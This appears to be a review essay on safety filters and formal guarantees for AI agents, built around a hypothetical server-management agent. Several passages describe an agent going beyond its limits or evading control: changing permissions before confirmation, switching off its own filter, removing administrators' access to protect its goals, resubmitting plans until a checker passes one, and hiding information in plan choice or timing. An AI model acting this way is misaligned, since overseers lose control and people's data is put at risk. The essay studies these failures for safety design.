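The middle-sized model succeeded more often with the shield because it had been changing permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model went back to get the confirmation. None of the 1,050 shielded episodes was unsafe, including those from three additional runs with more random sampling, so the average rate of unsafe episodes is below 0.29 percent at 95 percent confidence.

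The shield was tested in the same sandbox that produced the logs, although most of the agents were new to it. The guarantee fails if the engineer overlooks a possible result, if stopping can cause harm, or if the risk depends on something that the yes-or-no facts leave out. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test for such omissions. When they removed the yes-or-no fact for confirmation, the test found a problem in four of the seven state–action pairs that had enough data. But they stress that passing the test does not prove that the facts are sufficient. The sandbox had only five tools besides HALT, and an agent with a web browser and a command line would need far more facts.

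### Written rules for conversations

Few people could list the facts that determine whether a conversation with a distressed child is going well, so Ramnauth and colleagues rely on written rules and approximate measurements. In their system, the Grounded Observer, one model proposes a response and an observer checks it before the user sees it. The state includes the dialogue history and an estimate of the user's feelings, so the observer can detect gradual changes such as growing frustration.

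One rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the user seems frustrated. A response that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03, so the observer accepts it if the rule's tolerance is 0.05 and rejects it if the tolerance is 0.01. A designer can therefore make the ban on harmful content almost a hard constraint by giving it a very small tolerance, and make style rules soft by giving them larger ones. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, the system can use a response prepared in advance. The observer can also reject a response when rules conflict or when its assessment is too uncertain.

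Ramnauth and colleagues used the system in real settings for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools, without training the filter in a simulator. They report that it reduced drift into undesirable kinds of interaction. The assurance is still only empirical, and they say that an absolute guarantee is impossible because estimates of the user's state are uncertain and social norms are hard to define.

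The rules are also applied to the response itself, not to its consequences. If a user says that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the language model kindly suggests getting some rest, the response could pass every rule about tone and still leave a serious risk unaddressed. Ramnauth and colleagues propose adding a model that predicts how the conversation might continue, but the basic design does not include one.

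### Reachable sets and barriers inside the language model

Other filters treat the language model itself as the system to control. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) defines the failure set as the internal states that correspond to harmful responses. A classifier trained on safety datasets supplies the margin function. A value function identifies the states that will eventually lead to a harmful response, so the filter can act before any harmful words appear. Because the filter depends on a learned classifier, it offers only empirical assurance.

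Control barrier functions can also keep text generation away from toxic content, but they let it come arbitrarily close to the boundary. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a related function that keeps generation a chosen distance from the boundary. They model the transformer, the network inside a language model, with continuous-time equations and prove that generation that starts outside the margin never crosses it. The proof requires that the control input can influence the model in the necessary directions and that the classifier responds to the change. So far they have tested the method in simulations of a small transformer. Even if the proof holds, the filter would pass a toxic sentence that the classifier labels harmless.

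A filter around a robot avoids this problem, because detecting a collision does not require a judgement about language. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o drives a robot, and the filter uses data on the robot's motion to compute where it could be over the next few steps. The paper claims a formal guarantee against collisions. A competing filter without such a guarantee needed less computing but sometimes let the robot collide.

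### Using a language model to look ahead

Most agents work in settings that have neither a simulator nor a short list of relevant facts. Several recent guardrails therefore use a language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (2026) uses such predictions to revise single actions and whole plans. It reports clear gains in both safety and task success on OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, when large commercial models make the predictions. *DreamGuard* (2026) cautions that such lookahead can require a lot of computation for every action, and proposes a more efficient world model that predicts risk.

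*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the predictions themselves cause such gains. Four agents worked without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, or behind a gate that sent an action back for revision if the model predicted harm. In the main tests, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their effects. The table shows scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office-style workflows.

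| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents here, but two completed noticeably less of their work. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions. On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. This assurance is entirely empirical. The benchmarks were used to evaluate the agents, not to train the predictors.

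Advice had little effect partly because agents often did not ask for it. They requested predictions in 25 to 47 percent of cases on HarnessAudit and in at most 16 percent on the household tasks. When agents received a prediction on HarnessAudit, they changed their action about nine times out of ten, but the change seldom improved safety. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise found that many agents tend not to ask for predictions. When they do ask, they may consider only one possible future or favor their own reasoning over the simulation.

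The predictions were also unreliable. Most steps in the recorded runs were safe, so a predictor could be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. The predictions were even less reliable when the harm was several steps ahead, where lookahead should be most useful.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider its action, regardless of the prediction's content. They also gave agents sandbox-verified predictions of an action's result, but the agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

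## Whether the guarantees carry over to general planning agents

Control guarantees cover a general planning agent only if their assumptions hold for it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers. The agent can add and remove machines, install updates, move databases and change access rights. Its task is to cut the monthly bill without slowing the website, and it must never permanently lose the company's records.

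The table lists six premises and how an engineer could establish each one for the braking car.

| Premise | Braking car |
|---|---|
| The controller can measure the state | Sensors report gap and speed within a known error |
| Someone can write down the failure set | d < 0 |
| The model's errors have a known bound | Brake tests on the roads the car will use |
| A verified fallback exists | Full braking, then standing still |
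| No unsafe action gets past the filter | Every command passes through the filter on its way to the brakes |
| Disturbances stay within their bound | Tyres and road surfaces give 6 to 8 m/s² |

### What the agent cannot see

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) argues that safe control offers a framework for AI systems that interact with people. The full state consists of the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state, which summarises what the AI has observed. The AI has direct access only to its internal state. A learned world model predicts how that state changes, and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's actions from a set the designer allows. The safety value function and the perfect filter then follow as they do for a robot.

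The server agent observes logs and configuration files. Suppose one machine has had no traffic for 60 days. It might be abandoned, or it might hold the only copy of an archive that the accountants open once a year. The logs look the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from them whether deleting the machine would be harmless or would destroy the archive.

Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish the true failure set, where a person's critical needs go unmet, from an inferred one, which contains the internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. They prove that the AI never enters the inferred set, whatever its task policy proposes, if the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback policy will work, the fallback works from the initial state, and people act within the allowed set. The theorem still holds if the server agent wrongly concludes that the machine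 is abandoned and deletes it, even though the archive is lost.

Ideally, the internal state would account for every possibility consistent with the observations, including the archive. Nothing guarantees that a trained network will do this, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect that filters with learned components will provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. The company could make more of the state measurable by keeping a register of what each machine holds. It could also let the agent delete a machine only after the machine's owner has confirmed that it is empty.

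### Writing down what must not happen

Some failures are easy to define. The company can require two readable copies of every record in different buildings, and a simple program can count them. "Do nothing that harms the company" has no such test, so a designer would have to use a measurable substitute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) warns that a substitute that tracks harm in normal situations can stop tracking it once an AI optimises for the substitute. For example, if the backup software reports success whenever it writes a file, an agent cutting storage costs could satisfy a rule requiring successful backups by writing empty files.

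LeCun holds that fixed guardrail objectives make agents controllable. In his 2022 paper, he calls the hard-wired part of the cost the "intrinsic cost" and compares it to an animal's drives. It could include terms for pain, hunger, curiosity and empathy. An empathy term might, for example, lower the cost when people nearby seem happy. He wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour.

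Steve Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that some of these drives work against human control. An agent with a cost for hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. A server agent with a cost for downtime has a reason to take away the administrators' access, because administrators sometimes cause outages.

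Byrnes also doubts that the drives meant to make an agent kind would work. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at the details. He imagines that people label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, and engineers train a network on the labels and then freeze it. An agent could then get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful. The frozen network would have to evaluate situations unlike any in its training data, and so would the critic, a second network that estimates future costs. The planner makes this worse because it searches for plans with unusually low costs, including those that are low only because a network has made a mistake. It can find these plans even if the agent cannot change the frozen network.

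Byrnes claims that nobody has yet written down an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a highly capable agent to be controllable, though he does not claim that it is impossible. He would halt other work on the architecture until someone does. The objection is strongest for costs that a network has to estimate, such as human happiness or the toxicity of a chatbot's answer. A program that opens the backup files and counts the readable copies leaves the planner much less to exploit, but it guards against only one kind of harm.

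### A proof about a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or a bound on the probability that it does. An output reaches the world only after the verifier approves it. One of their examples is a data centre, where the specification covers the allocation of computing power, legal limits on its use, and security.

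"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator, which is roughly what LeCun proposes, is level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are level 3.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the server agent takes 200 actions a day and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 98 percent for a day but only 55 percent for 30 days. A guarantee of 99 percent for a year would require an ε of about one in 7 million. The true risk may be much lower, since most model errors are harmless, but someone still has to justify the value of ε.

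One proposal is to deploy an AI for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier. But thirty one-day guarantees of 98 percent multiply to about 55 percent for the whole thirty days, unless engineers use the interruptions to find and correct errors in the model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that bugs in the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software would not make it fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. He adds that the most serious AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model or measure in enough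 detail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three components only shift the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model has to be sound but not exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model can't predict the temperature itself. Likewise, a model of the servers doesn't have to predict which disk will fail. It can allow for any one disk failing at any time, and the verifier can check that the records would survive. These possible failures play the same role as the set D in robust control, and the guarantee has the same weakness, since it doesn't cover events outside the set, such as a fire that destroys every disk in the room.

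A commenter on Dickson's essay says it attacks a straw man. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the whole human body, but some proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a machine that makes only sequences from a list approved by a safety board. The company could similarly restrict its agent to approved commands. The software then wouldn't need to model the consequences of each command, but the people who write the list would still have to judge those consequences.

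Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and in another comment there he calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. Control engineers have good reason to use both, because a guarantee depends on assumptions that a monitor can check. His demand for a demonstration is harder to answer, and another commenter could reply only that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way.

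### Actions that someone can undo

Stopping is not always a safe fallback for the server agent, because it may be halfway through moving a database. Ammann describes a shield-like arrangement in which an advanced controller runs the system while the verifier checks, at least two steps ahead, that a simpler controller could still recover it.

For the servers, the simpler controller could restore the latest snapshot, a saved copy of all the data and settings. Engineers can test this by restoring snapshots on spare machines. Restoring a snapshot undoes a bad update or a mistaken deletion, although the company loses whatever it recorded after the snapshot. It doesn't help if the agent has published customers' addresses, because people who have seen the addresses will still know them.

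The company can extend the fallback by making more actions reversible. For example, the agent could disconnect an idle machine and keep its disk instead of deleting it. Keeping the disk for 90 days would not protect an archive that the accountants open once a year, so the company would have to store it for more than a year, which uses up part of the money the agent was supposed to save. The filter could require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending data outside the company.

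### A filter that the agent could switch off

Unlike a braking car, the server agent might be able to rewrite its own safety filter, because the filter is a program on a computer and the agent has administrator rights. If the filter slows down updates, disabling it could look like an ordinary way to save time. Even a perfect safe set gives no protection once actions bypass the filter. Bajcsy and Fisac are therefore optimistic only if there is a secure mechanism that unauthorised parties cannot remove or alter.

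Of the six premises, this is probably the one that engineers know best how to satisfy. They can run the filter on a separate machine that the agent can't access, and keep the passwords for the backups there too. Proofs about software help, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

### People react to the agent

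People change their behaviour in response to a new controller, unlike the wind acting on a drone. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. That safety record no longer applies if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

Suppose that in two years of records, when an administrator approved each request by hand, the company's teams never requested more than 40 terabytes (TB) of new storage in a day. The engineer keeps 50 TB free so that the databases never run out of space. The agent approves requests within seconds, so the teams stop tidying up their storage and start larger projects. Their peak daily demand becomes 30 TB plus half of the free storage they can see.

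With 50 TB free, the peak is 55 TB, and the databases run out of space. If the engineer raises the reserve to 55 TB, the peak rises to 57.5 TB. A reserve of 60 TB is enough. But if the teams used all of the visible free space instead of half, the peak would be 30 TB plus the reserve, and no reserve would be enough. The two years of data don't show this, because the agent's own speed caused the change. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should assume such shifts will happen, since powerful AI tends to create unprecedented situations.

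The most conservative choice of the allowed set, which Bajcsy and Fisac include, contains everything that people might do. Under this choice, an administrator can walk into the server room and destroy every disk, so the company's records are never safe and the maximal safe set is empty. The designer therefore has to exclude some behaviour, such as harmful actions by people who know the consequences. That is reasonable for loyal employees but not for attackers, who may study how the agent responds and look for a way to exploit it.

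Enforcing the bound is more reliable. If the storage system refuses any request that would take the day's total above 50 TB, the limit holds however the teams behave. The teams may still react to the limit, for example by keeping records in private accounts that the agent can't back up.

### A capable planner finds the model's mistakes

Planners tend to select plans that the model overrates, and a more capable planner can search through more of them. Suppose that one plan in a million would lose data although the model rates it as safe, and that these plans score better on the planner's objective than safe plans because they skip a backup. An engineer who tests the model on 100,000 random plans has a 90 percent chance of finding no such plan. A planner that considers 1,000 plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. A planner that considers ten million independent plans is almost certain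 to find one and will probably choose it.

With an error bound that holds for every state and action, a planner could rule out plans that appear safe only because the model is wrong. But statistical tests of learned models usually limit only how often the model is wrong, so the planner may still find such plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification be bounded, so that an AI can satisfy it completely and gains nothing by pushing further. This removes one reason to exploit errors, since an agent that already has two copies of every record gets no credit for a third. But the agent also has to cut the bill, so it still benefits from a plan that only appears to keep two copies.

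Omohundro proposes making the AI supply a proof of safety with each plan. A gatekeeper, a simple program between the AI and the world, then checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it thoroughly. The gatekeeper rejects every faulty proof but accepts a valid proof based on a wrong model. For example, if the model omits that two disks share a power supply, a capable AI can give a valid proof that a dangerous plan is safe.

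Critics also worry that an AI could hide harmful effects in a plan that passes the check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The AI can then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Without that requirement, if eight plans were equally good, the AI's choice among them could convey up to three more bits. A commenter points out that the time the AI takes to answer could also carry information.

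A planner has more difficulty exploiting an error in one model if a second, independent model also checks the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundant parts, in which two components that each fail independently at most once in n cases both fail at most once in n² cases. If two independent models each pass one in 1,000 unsafe plans, one in a million gets past both. But models that learned from the same logs share some errors. If the second model repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, about one in 10,000 unsafe plans gets past both. The second check should use different evidence, for example by carrying out the plan on spare machines and trying to read the records afterwards.

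The planner must also not be able to use the second check as a guide to getting unsafe plans through. If each unsafe plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing and the agent can submit revised plans without limit, one will probably pass within about 700 attempts. Baheri and Wei's limit of four blocked calls in a row would keep the chance of an unsafe plan passing below half a percent for each task.

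### How much a restricted domain can cover

Restricting the domain helps with all six premises, since it leaves fewer facts to measure, fewer failures to define and fewer actions to search. Ammann considers Guaranteed Safe AI suitable for power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The server agent falls between these cases, because disks follow known statistics but employees do not. Engineers also have to check that the domain is actually closed. In 2026, some test environments that AI developers had assumed were closed were open.

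Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates argue guarantees are necessary for powerful general AI, but use closed, well-understood domains to argue that they are feasible. Ammann acknowledges that each application may be narrow, but expects engineers to cover many fields by building many of them with the same methods. A commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work this would include, but nobody in the discussion gives an estimate.

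LeCun wants agents that can take on tasks nobody has specified in advance. If a company restricts its agent to 40 tested operations, engineers may be able to verify each operation and many of their combinations. But if a fault occurs that none of the 40 can repair, the company can either call an engineer or give the agent broader permissions that the verification does not cover.
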